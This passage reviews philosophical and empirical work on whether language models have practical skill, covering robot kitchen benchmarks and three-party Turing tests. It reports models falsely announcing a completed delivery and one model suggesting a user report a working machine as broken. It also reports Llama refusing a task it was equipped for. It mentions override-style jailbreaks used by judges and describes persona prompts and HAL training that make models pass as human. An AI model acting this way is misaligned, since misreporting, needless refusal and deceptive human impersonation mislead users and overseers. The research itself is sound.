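Ryle's examples of knowing how include playing chess, arguing and making jokes, so his distinction does not separate mental work from physical work, though people often use it that way. By his standard, a language model that repairs a fault in an unfamiliar program has done more than recite facts about programming. Language models therefore have some practical skills, though not pouring coffee, and the retort about recipes is wrong if it means they have none.

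In their paper "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Part of their argument concerns grammar. To know where the mugs are is to know, of some place, that the mugs are there. Likewise, they argued, to know how to pour is to know, of some way of moving, that it is a way for you to pour. They answered the regress argument by saying that people can act on a fact without consulting it first. Someone who turns a door handle to leave a room knows that this opens the door, but need not think about it.

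This account must explain how a beginner can watch an expert pour, correctly believe that this is a way for him to pour too, and still spill coffee into the saucer. Stanley and Williamson say that he knows the fact, but not under a "practical mode of presentation". They compare him to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire and doesn't realise that they are his own. The man has a true belief about himself, but not in the form that would make him act. Critics suspect that the practical mode is just the missing skill under another name.

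Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a model that has read every recipe may still not know how to make coffee, because it could know all the relevant facts in a form a mechanical arm can't use. Both sides accept that someone can recite the steps without knowing how to carry them out, so the coffee test can't settle which side is right.

### Why the recipe came first

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

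His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to leave fewer descendants. Humans inherited the resulting abilities and use them mostly without noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. Picking up a mug feels easier to us than long division because we are much better at it. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

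This reasoning explains why engineers underestimated physical skills, but the evolutionary age of an ability only roughly predicts machine progress. Seeing is much older than talking, yet computers could label photographs long before they could hold a decent conversation.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks the explanation lies in how developers train models. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he argues that a neural network can become extremely good at a task it can practise. For it to practise, developers must be able to restart the task after each attempt, run a great many attempts and score each one automatically. Programming fits well because a computer can run a program against a set of tests thousands of times and record whether it passes. According to MarketNews, which reposted the text, Karpathy expects slower progress on creative and strategic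 work and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

His comparison in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* is between OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles silly questions, and its best paid coding model, which can spend an hour coherently restructuring a large body of code. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the voice mode runs on an older and weaker model. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, passes on a better example, in which models that are excellent at code and mathematics go wrong on whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. (The car has to get there too.)

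Making coffee is a poor fit for this kind of training, mainly because it is slow to practise. Somebody has to wash up and refill the machine after every attempt. If an attempt and the clean-up took fifteen minutes, one robot would make 96 attempts in a full day. A simulated kitchen would be much faster, but it would be useful only if the simulated liquid splashed like real coffee. Scoring is a smaller problem, because a camera can usually detect whether there is coffee in the cup, although only the householder can say whether it tastes right.

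Walking is a useful case for comparing the two explanations. It is an ancient skill, so on Moravec's reasoning it should be about as hard for machines as handling objects. On Karpathy's account it should be easier, because a simulated robot can fall over millions of times without breaking, and a computer can easily measure how far it walked. Engineers have had a lot of success teaching legged robots to walk in simulation, which favours Karpathy's account here.

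Whether a task can be scored may depend on how good the models are. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave twelve models from a three-year period the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked impossible to verify. Some physical and common-sense tasks may look uncheckable today for the same reason.

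### What models know about bodies

Training might explain why a model can't pour, but a model without a body could also be missing some of the facts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and models rate about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven scales that don't ask about a specific sense or movement, such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to imagine the thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including awareness of the inside of the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

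Xu and colleagues gave closely matching instructions to four models and ran each model four times. For example, a model might have to rate how much people experience "flower" by smelling, or through actions of the torso. They then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as two people agree with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

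| Model | Seven general scales | Six senses | Five body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives some of the underlying correlations for the two OpenAI models. A correlation of 1 means the model ranks the words exactly as people do, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Both models scored above 0.90 on whether a word is good or bad, but on actions with the foot or leg, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 scored 0.58. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often in writing, so models have less to learn from.

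GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved on the text-only models most clearly on scales related to vision. The researchers see this as a sign that visual input makes a model's concepts more human-like. This is plausible, but GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not published. The pattern was also much weaker for the two Google models, where how closely a scale relates to vision explained about 26% of the variation in improvement, compared with about 70% for the OpenAI models.

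The ratings can't fully establish Xu's claim, quoted in DW's *AI art can't match human creativity, yet* (2025), that a language model "can't truly represent what a flower is in all its richness". A rating of how strongly people smell flowers is a fact about people, which a model could learn from text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings improved models' performance, although the models had still not smelled anything. Xu and colleagues also cite research in which people born with little or no sight represented colours much as sighted people do. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, think it is still unclear how much sensory experience language contains.

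The four models are also old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one of two tests, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales covering areas such as the senses, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated maximum of 0.89, and larger models did better.

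In the other test, run first, they gave the models 293 abstract words and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. Given "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared the proportions for each word with those from people. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.37, against an estimated human maximum of 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more mere word associations than people did, and fewer feelings.

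A recent model can say quite accurately how emotional a word is when asked, but it doesn't bring up emotion where people would. This may partly be a matter of style, since post-training encourages informative answers and mentioning a feeling of awe adds little information. As with recipes, the model has the information but doesn't use it as a person would.

### The paralysed barista and the vending machine

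A barista who becomes paralysed after twenty years in the job can no longer make coffee, but she still knows how long to steam the milk and what a bad grind sounds like, and she could talk a beginner through the process. Stanley and Williamson use a similar case, a pianist who loses both arms and still knows how to play. A vending machine can make tolerable coffee without knowing anything. So we can't tell whether someone or something knows how to make coffee just from whether they can make it.

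The barista learned her trade with her hands, so a closer match for a language model would be someone paralysed from birth who has read everything about coffee. That person could know a great deal and still be wrong about how hard to press down the grounds.

When a person fails at a task, the failure is often good evidence that they don't know how to do it. According to *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, people can perform a new task from instructions and can typically describe a task once they have learned it. If an able-bodied adult recites a recipe and then can't follow it, we reasonably suspect that he memorised it without understanding it. But a language model with no robot attached will fail to make coffee whether or not it understands the recipe, so by Bayes' rule its failure should not change our estimate of whether it does.

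A robot's failure is more informative, but any of the five steps could have caused it. Replacing part of the system with a person can help locate the fault. A volunteer who has never made coffee could wear a camera and do only what the model tells her. If she makes a good cup in a strange kitchen, the model had enough facts, planning and perception, and the robot's trouble was probably in its movements. The volunteer's own skill would help, though, since she already knows how to pour. In the reverse test, a person steers the robot by remote control. If the person succeeds, the robot's body is good enough and the fault lies in the software that controls it.

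Success would mean more in a hundred randomly chosen houses than in one. The vending machine, like Block's lookup machine, relies on its builders having done all the thinking beforehand, and it could not use somebody else's percolator. A robot that made good coffee in 95 of the hundred houses would have to perceive, plan, handle objects and recover from mistakes in places its builders had never seen. That is real competence, and Nilsson would presumably give it some credit. It would not show that the robot works as a person does, or that it knows what coffee tastes like. The robot could pass even if it found a mug by opening every cupboard from left to right, which would seem very odd in a human guest.

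## Physical trials: language models and robots in kitchens

Companies that build advanced household robots often use a language model to plan what the robot does next, such as fetching a mug, and a second model to turn each plan into movements of the joints. Researchers can test the planning on its own by giving a language model a simple body that takes almost no skill to move.

### Passing the butter

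In October 2025 the company Andon Labs put six language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The robot had no arms, so people had to load and unload it. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) ran each model as an agent that received photographs and a map and chose actions such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map or messaging somebody. Ordinary software carried out each action and steered around obstacles.

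Sharrock and colleagues split the job of bringing someone butter into five smaller tasks and added the whole delivery as a sixth. Each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people steered the same robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
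| Search | Go to the exit and find some parcels | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Tell from photographs which parcel probably holds butter | 80% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the recipient isn't at the marked desk, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the recipient has confirmed taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
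| Whole delivery | Collect the butter, hand it over and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

People averaged 95% over the six tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40%, Claude Opus 4.1 37%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini ER 1.5 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. The order of the leading models means little, because 40% is 12 successes in 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 had 11. The gap between the models and people is much harder to attribute to chance. People succeeded with the same wheels and camera, so most of the models' failures must have come from their decisions. The models even had an advantage, because the researchers had designed the controls for language models.

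Several models handled the robot as if nobody else were involved. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and set off for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. No model noticed that the recipient had left the desk. The instructions may have contributed, since the models had been told that the office was very busy and that they should ask questions only when a task required it. But under the same instructions, Gemini ER 1.5 failed three of its full deliveries by asking too many questions. The waiting task also confused people somewhat, and one of them failed it.

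The models also used the map poorly. When they could travel only four metres at a time, they tended to pick points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls in between. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% score on this task to luck, because after enough failed moves the robot would drift round a corner and end up close to the kitchen.

In the parcel task, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly singled out a paper bag as the likely target and turned the robot for a better view. It turned too far, lost sight of the parcels and gave up. This counts as a failure, although trying to get a closer look was sensible. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, even though its instructions explained that people would use the tray.

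Gemini 2.5 Pro once failed in a more human-sounding way. "Pass the butter" comes from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a robot is appalled to learn that passing butter is its only purpose. The model replied with the robot's words instead of doing the task. A person might well make the same joke, but would probably still do the task afterwards.

Gemini ER 1.5 has extra training for robotics but scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training did not help. That conclusion seems premature. They also note that Gemini ER 1.5 responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may have started from a weaker model. The two scores also differ by only four successes in thirty.

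### A person as the robot's body

A blogger in London tried something close to the experiment in which a volunteer with a camera carries out a model's instructions. The blogger sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 photographs of the flat and made a mug of coffee by more or less following its directions.

Claude had trouble from the start. It took something white behind a door for a washing machine, and the blogger, following its directions, ended up in the living room. One reader thought the blogger had gone through the wrong door. In the kitchen, Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a blue flask for a black French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, even though a jar of instant coffee stood beside the cocoa. But it asked for another photograph of the cocoa before going on.

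The kitchen had a kettle, but none of the photographs showed it and Claude never asked the blogger to photograph the whole room, so it had the water boiled in the saucepan. Then it misjudged which burner the pan was on, and the blogger quietly moved the pan. A visitor would have easily glanced around the room on the way in, but Claude had to ask for each view separately and tended to make do with what it had already seen. It did better on the details of making coffee, such as having to push in the stove knob before turning it.

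One reader counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without human help. An experienced person would need perhaps seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar flat, so the reader estimated that Claude made roughly one such mistake for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If mistakes occur at random at that rate, Claude's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes without one is e^(−t/2.3). That chance is one half for a task of about 1.6 minutes (2.3 × ln 2) and only about 5% for the seven-minute coffee task.

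These numbers are very uncertain. The reader's range for the 1.6 minutes, which Claude worked out, ran from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. Even that range holds only if the three mistakes were independent, and poor eyesight could easily have caused them all. The blogger also decided when to be helpful and when to be literal, and no human gave directions from the same photographs for comparison. Another reader, who gives technical support for factory equipment, thought a skilled person would beat Claude by less than most people expect. This reader had once spent 20 minutes discovering that a network cable was missing, after asking someone to check "the cables" without saying there should be three.

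Other readers repeated the trial in their own homes with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in a flat that was smaller and tidier than the blogger's. GPT-5.5 took six minutes, and its only plausible failure was omitting the instruction to open the kettle before putting it under the tap. The kitchen in that trial was next to the front door, so the model didn't have to search for it.

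Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 failed badly in another home. One of them repeatedly told the person to press a button that was not the power button, then suggested telling the owner that the espresso machine was broken. These are single attempts in different kitchens, and people may be more likely to report surprising results. Still, a 2026 model has apparently talked someone through making coffee with hardly any help, so the original trial is poor evidence of what current models can do.

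### Guessing what is in a closed cupboard

A single kitchen can't show whether a model knows where people generally keep things. For *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) collected photographs of 74 kitchens from the people who used them, and recorded where objects such as bottle openers, painkillers and screwdrivers were actually kept. They used these to create 100 test questions, each asking which closed drawer or cupboard in a photograph held a given object. There were about 19 to choose from in each photograph, on average.

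Three people who did not know the kitchens guessed correctly only 38%, 36% and 27% of the time, though the paper describes this sort of guess as effortless for humans. Random guessing was right 6% of the time. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, scored 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1%.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because people and GPT-4o did different tasks. Levi Richter and colleagues showed people a picture with the containers already marked, and people only had to choose one. GPT-4o had to give the coordinates of a box around the right container. The researchers divided the area where its box overlapped the true one by the total area the two boxes covered, and counted the answer as correct if the result was at least 0.5. GPT-4o could therefore choose the right drawer and still get no credit because it drew the box too low.

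Levi Richter and colleagues also built a system that didn't have to draw a box on the photograph. One program found the drawers and cupboard doors and measured their positions. Another turned each into a short description, such as a tall, narrow cupboard door above the counter, and a language model chose from the list. This system scored 23% with both GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.3. The language models seem to contain quite a lot of information about where people keep things, even though models that worked directly from the photograph could not express it as a box.

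With only 100 questions, the difference between 23% and GPT-4o's 8% was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference between the system and the people was not significant either. A larger set of 370 questions, based on where other people guessed the objects would be, gave a similar order, with 28% for the GPT-4 version, 14% for GPT-4o and about 36% for people.

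A wrong guess may not matter much in a real kitchen, because a guest can just try the next cupboard. A good first guess matters more for a robot that takes a minute to open a door.

### The Edinburgh coffee robot

*Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025, describes a robotic arm that, unlike these models, had to pour something. Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025) told the arm that they were tired, that friends were coming for cake, and that they would like a hot drink and a plate decorated with an animal.

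Speech recognition software passed the request to GPT-4, along with a picture of the scene. GPT-4 chose coffee and broke the job into steps such as finding a mug, scooping the coffee and pouring the water. For each step, it looked up examples in a code library the researchers had prepared, which covered pouring, scooping, opening doors and handing things over. Giving a model relevant documents to consult is called retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4 then adapted the examples into a new program, which the arm's controller ran.

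GPT-4's program sets out the steps, much like a recipe, and a controller uses sensor readings to make constant small adjustments to the arm's movements. A depth camera locates the mug and can follow it if somebody moves it. A force sensor takes 100 readings a second, and the controller uses the changing weight to work out how much water the arm has poured. When the arm sets the mug down, the controller detects contact with the table from a sudden upward push. At low speed the arm's pouring error was about 5 grams in every 100, and it became less accurate when it tipped the container faster.

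The kitchen trial did include some of the difficulties of making coffee. The request was vague, and according to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines*, the arm could work out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. But an arm can't enter a house and find the kitchen. The researchers had also lined up its camera with a printed marker and knew which cup it would use.

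The vision system recognised that white cup every time under the conditions of the experiment. It succeeded about 90% of the time when 20 to 30% of the cup was hidden, but only about 20% of the time when 80 to 90% was hidden. In early tests it also confused objects of similar shape. Recognising a mug in a stranger's cupboard, where mugs partly hide one another, would be much harder.

The main results measure parts of the task and describe a completed demonstration, but they don't include how often the arm made coffee over many attempts. Mon-Williams and colleagues did compare the plans written for 80 requests, and found that GPT-4's score for being accurate without making things up rose from 0.74 to 0.88 when it could look up examples. This score rates the plans but doesn't measure how many of them would have produced coffee.

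### From pictures to movements

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model instead of a library of code. It takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", and outputs the next small movement. For an arm, the movement can be seven numbers: three for where to move the gripper, three for how to turn it and one for how far to open it. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model produces the next movement.

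Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, so it has some information about what a plate looks like before it controls an arm. They then train it on examples of movement. In an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains that somebody steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. This is similar to training a language model, but the model learns to predict the operator's next action instead of the next piece of text.

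The designer had expected some of his challenges, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robot did them using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. A person opening a lock in the dark relies on touch instead. The robot's movements may look human because it copied them from a human, even though it uses quite different information to guide them.

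An ordinary language model can't easily control a robot arm on its own. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several models directly move a simulated arm in a kitchen. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next command, so slow replies did not cause the failures.

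Much of the difficulty was in judging where things were. When the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, could mark a point on the picture and get its distance, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

Berman and colleagues then paired the language models with a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. Every language model did far better than it had alone. But on the 40 tasks familiar from MolmoAct's training, every pair did worse than MolmoAct without supervision, because the language models interfered with good movements. On three new tasks outside its training, which MolmoAct never completed alone, some pairs succeeded.

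The researchers also had models control a real robot dog that could already walk. None of the models tested could use its camera to guide it through one lap of an office corridor. They missed openings, or turned too far and went back the way they had come. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, judged it to be safely off to one side and walked the dog straight into it. Grok 4.1 Fast, searching for a table marked with a blue X, steered the dog towards the table's reflection in a glass door.

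These were informal runs, but the mistakes resemble those in Butter-Bench, and some of the models were newer. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated Butter-Bench on models from 2026, so the benchmark's 40% score is best read as a result for autumn 2025. The improvement in the coffee trials suggests that newer models might at least be better at recognising the right parcel. The robot dog gives less reason to expect them to find their way back to the charger.

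### Household robots in 2026

Robot companies publish many videos, but a video can show the one attempt in twenty that worked. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence up to February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. For each household task, they examined how reliable the robots were and whether the robots had worked in homes and with objects that were not part of their training.

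| Task | What robots had managed | Evidence from unfamiliar homes |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | 50 new items folded in one new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Every part of the job, though often not at the first try | Claimed by the company, for new homes and new objects |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Separate parts, such as loading a dishwasher; no robot did the whole job | Claimed for some parts |
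| Taking out the rubbish | Separate parts; no robot closed the bag | None |
| Cooking a simple meal | Fragments, such as an omelette or a sandwich | None |

The laundry percentages and the claims about bedrooms come from Physical Intelligence, which makes the models, so they are not independent. One comparison is still informative. The company trained a model on data from about 104 homes and tested it in homes it had never seen, where it did nearly as well as a model trained in those homes. This suggests that varied training can make up for much of what a robot doesn't know about a particular house. Rivière and Denain do not say how many new homes the company used.

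The highest success rates come from much narrower tasks. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. The company also reports that a robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Napkins and towels are flat and vary much less than a family's laundry.

Human help is easy to miss in a video. Loki Robotics says its wheeled robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, with people taking over by remote control in many unusual cases. In a video of 1X's Neo robot watering plants, the robot doesn't appear to be acting on its own. Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into a bin in the company's training warehouse, but it didn't have to take the bag out of an indoor bin or carry it anywhere. Companies also often speed up their footage, by as much as ten times for tidying.

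Scientific American's headline that robots beat a set of household challenges within months overstates the results. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's success rate on these tasks averaged about 52%. A video of a robot completing a task shows that the task is possible, but few people would keep a household robot that failed about half the time.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a less encouraging figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The 88% isn't directly comparable with Physical Intelligence's figures, because a failure rate depends on the choice of tasks and on whether the robots worked in real homes or in a simulation. Both sources' figures could be accurate if only one set of robots had practised its tasks.

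Independent trials that would settle such differences are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that somebody has to buy the robots and put everything back after each attempt, neither of which is necessary when testing a chatbot. It also reports that in RoboArena, where volunteers compare robot models in pairs, some teams that signed up to judge often failed to complete their assigned evaluations.

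### Whether a robot has passed the coffee test

None of these trials met the conditions of the coffee test, which requires a robot to arrive at a stranger's house and make and serve coffee without physical help. In their review, Rivière and Denain report no robot that had passed the test by February 2026, and they place cooking at an early stage of research. A robot may have passed since then, but the evidence up to that point suggests that much work remained.

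Different systems have managed different parts of the task. The Edinburgh arm made coffee, but in a kitchen its builders had prepared. Physical Intelligence's robots have done laundry, tidying and wiping in unfamiliar homes, but have not worked there with a coffee machine they had never seen. GPT-5.5 directed coffee-making in an unfamiliar kitchen, with a person to fill the kettle and notice when something was about to spill.

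A company that combined these parts could probably film a robot making coffee in someone's home before the robot could do so reliably. The filmed attempt would not count as a pass if a person was controlling the robot remotely.

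## Imitation tests: whether judges can tell a model from a person

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran an experiment based on Turing's imitation game, in which people chatted by text with a person and a language model at the same time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they report that participants often took the model for the person. They first released the results in 2025, and PNAS published them in May 2026 with an added replication.

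### How the test worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, one participant acted as the judge and had two text conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with a computer program. The other participant and the program each tried to persuade the judge that they were human. The program's replies arrived after a delay based on message length, so that its speed would not reveal it.

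Each round lasted up to five minutes. The judge then chose which of the two was human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge was trying to identify. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 rounds, with a median length of eight messages.

A program's win rate is the share of its games in which the judge chose it over the real person as the human. A judge who could not tell them apart would choose the program half the time, for a win rate of 50%. This three-party test is stricter than one in which the judge talks to a single partner, where a program can do well just because some judges call everyone human. Jones and Bergen note that in earlier three-party tests, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

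A score of 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying. To check this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from the 1960s, which an attentive judge should usually spot.

| Program and instructions | Students | Prolific | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
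| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so many of them were clearly paying attention. If every attentive judge spotted ELIZA and everyone else picked at random, ELIZA's 23% would mean that 46% of the verdicts were guesses. Guessing pulls every program's score towards 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. It matters more for LLaMa's 45% among the students. On the same assumption, the attentive students would have chosen the real person over LLaMa about 57% of the time, a modest ability that the guesses partly hid.

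### What the persona prompt added

Without a persona, a model received a brief instruction saying that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also received some background, including the instructions given to the human players, recent news and, for the student games, the current psychology courses. With the persona prompt, the model was also asked to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this prompt and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models.

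The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4o never received the persona prompt in this experiment, so its 21% win rate is weak evidence of how well it can imitate people. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* puts that 21% next to GPT-4.5's 73%, but the fair comparison is with the 36% that GPT-4.5 scored without the persona prompt.

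One might object that the researchers who wrote the prompt did the imitating. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. Their reply works if the question is whether somebody could use a language model to pass as human, but it is weaker if the question is whether a model comes across as human without being given a persona. The scores without a persona are better evidence about that. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what doing so takes.

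A newer model seems to have managed that part too. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment as the human players and asked it to write its own role prompt. They expected it to fail because models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

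The researchers did add one instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human's. This may have helped the model a good deal, since long answers are one of the easiest ways to recognise a chatbot. The sample is also small, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from clearly worse than chance to about two-thirds correct.

### What the judges asked and what gave the models away

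Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games, and in half they asked about such things as opinions, feelings and humour. In 19% they simply asked whether the other party was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind of questioning Turing had imagined, in only 12%.

The most successful judges said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it has been told. Few judges did either. Jones and Bergen caution that the tricks themselves may not have helped, because the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful, as we would expect given the gaming problem.

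Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typo or casual wording, followed by how smoothly the conversation went. They were more likely to be right when their reasons concerned whether the witness answered questions directly or lacked knowledge that any AI should have, which means a model must sometimes feign ignorance to pass.

Style was an even worse guide in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen scored each type of clue from −1, if it always led to a wrong verdict, to 1, if it always led to a correct one. Linguistic clues scored −0.35. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and one cited a missing comma. Looking for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14. Probing for known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, but the last result fell just short of statistical significance.

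### How a model can seem more human than a person

A program can be judged human more often than real people are because, according to Jones and Bergen, the test measures likeness to humans only indirectly. A judge compares each witness with his or her own idea of how people write and how AI writes, and either idea can be wrong. If judges expect an AI to be polite and formal, they will choose a model that uses slang as the human over a careful, polite person.

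Two verdicts in *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) show this happening. In one, a judge was completely confident that a real person was an AI, partly because the judge thought nobody would bring "chips and guac to friendsgiving". In the other, a judge was equally confident that GPT-4o was human because it used "texting language" such as "hbu" and "prob". Some of the people who chose ELIZA as the human made a similar mistake, because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

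A 73% win rate could be seen as failing the test, since judges who are wrong that consistently must be responding to some difference. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ from each other too. If two real people competed, one might win most of the time because of a livelier manner, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. They also suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be easy to test, and if the people caught up, the persona would explain most of GPT-4.5's advantage.

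The effect also appears when judges only read the conversation, so it does not depend on the model charming the person it is talking to. Rathi and colleagues gave 50 students transcripts of earlier chats, each with a single witness, and asked whether the witness was a human or an AI. The readers were right 60% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 64% for the people who had held the conversations. The readers judged GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when its prompt told it to write informally and make spelling mistakes, compared with only 73% for real people.

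### Training a model to seem human

If judges rely on a fairly small set of clues, a developer could find those clues and train a model to produce them. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) did this in *HAL* (Human Aligning LLMs), using Jones and Bergen's transcripts. They kept 557 games in which both conversations ran to at least 50 words. The original judges had been right in only 55% of these games.

Hasan and colleagues first had GPT-5 read each pair of conversations, guess which witness was human and give its reasons. It was right 65% of the time. They grouped its 2,735 reasons by similarity and reduced them to 32 traits. These include keeping replies brief and casual, making small typos, admitting ignorance, mentioning concrete local places, and sometimes getting impatient and ending the chat.

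GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, found the weights that best separated the human conversations from the AI ones. The 16 traits with the largest weights did almost as well as all 32, and Hasan and colleagues built a score from them:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ − 2.66

Each *a* is a trait's rating and each *w* is that trait's weight. The estimated probability that the writer is human is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Brief, casual replies have the largest weight, 1.37. If their rating rises from 2 to 5 and nothing else changes, the score rises by about 4.1, which multiplies the odds that the writer is human by about 60. Typos and informal grammar have a weight of 0.71, and writing in lower case has a weight of 0.47.

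Some weights are negative, including those for slang (−0.22) and natural, idiomatic phrasing (−0.73). Because the traits overlap, a negative weight means only that the trait pointed towards an AI after accounting for the others, not that people don't use idioms. The persona prompt may also have contributed, since it included an instruction to use slang and the models may have overdone it.

The score correctly separated human from AI conversations about 77% of the time, much better than the original judges. In 146 conversations from a study of cancer care, a randomly chosen human conversation outscored a randomly chosen AI one about 91% of the time. That study used the much older GPT-3.5, though, so this was a fairly easy case.

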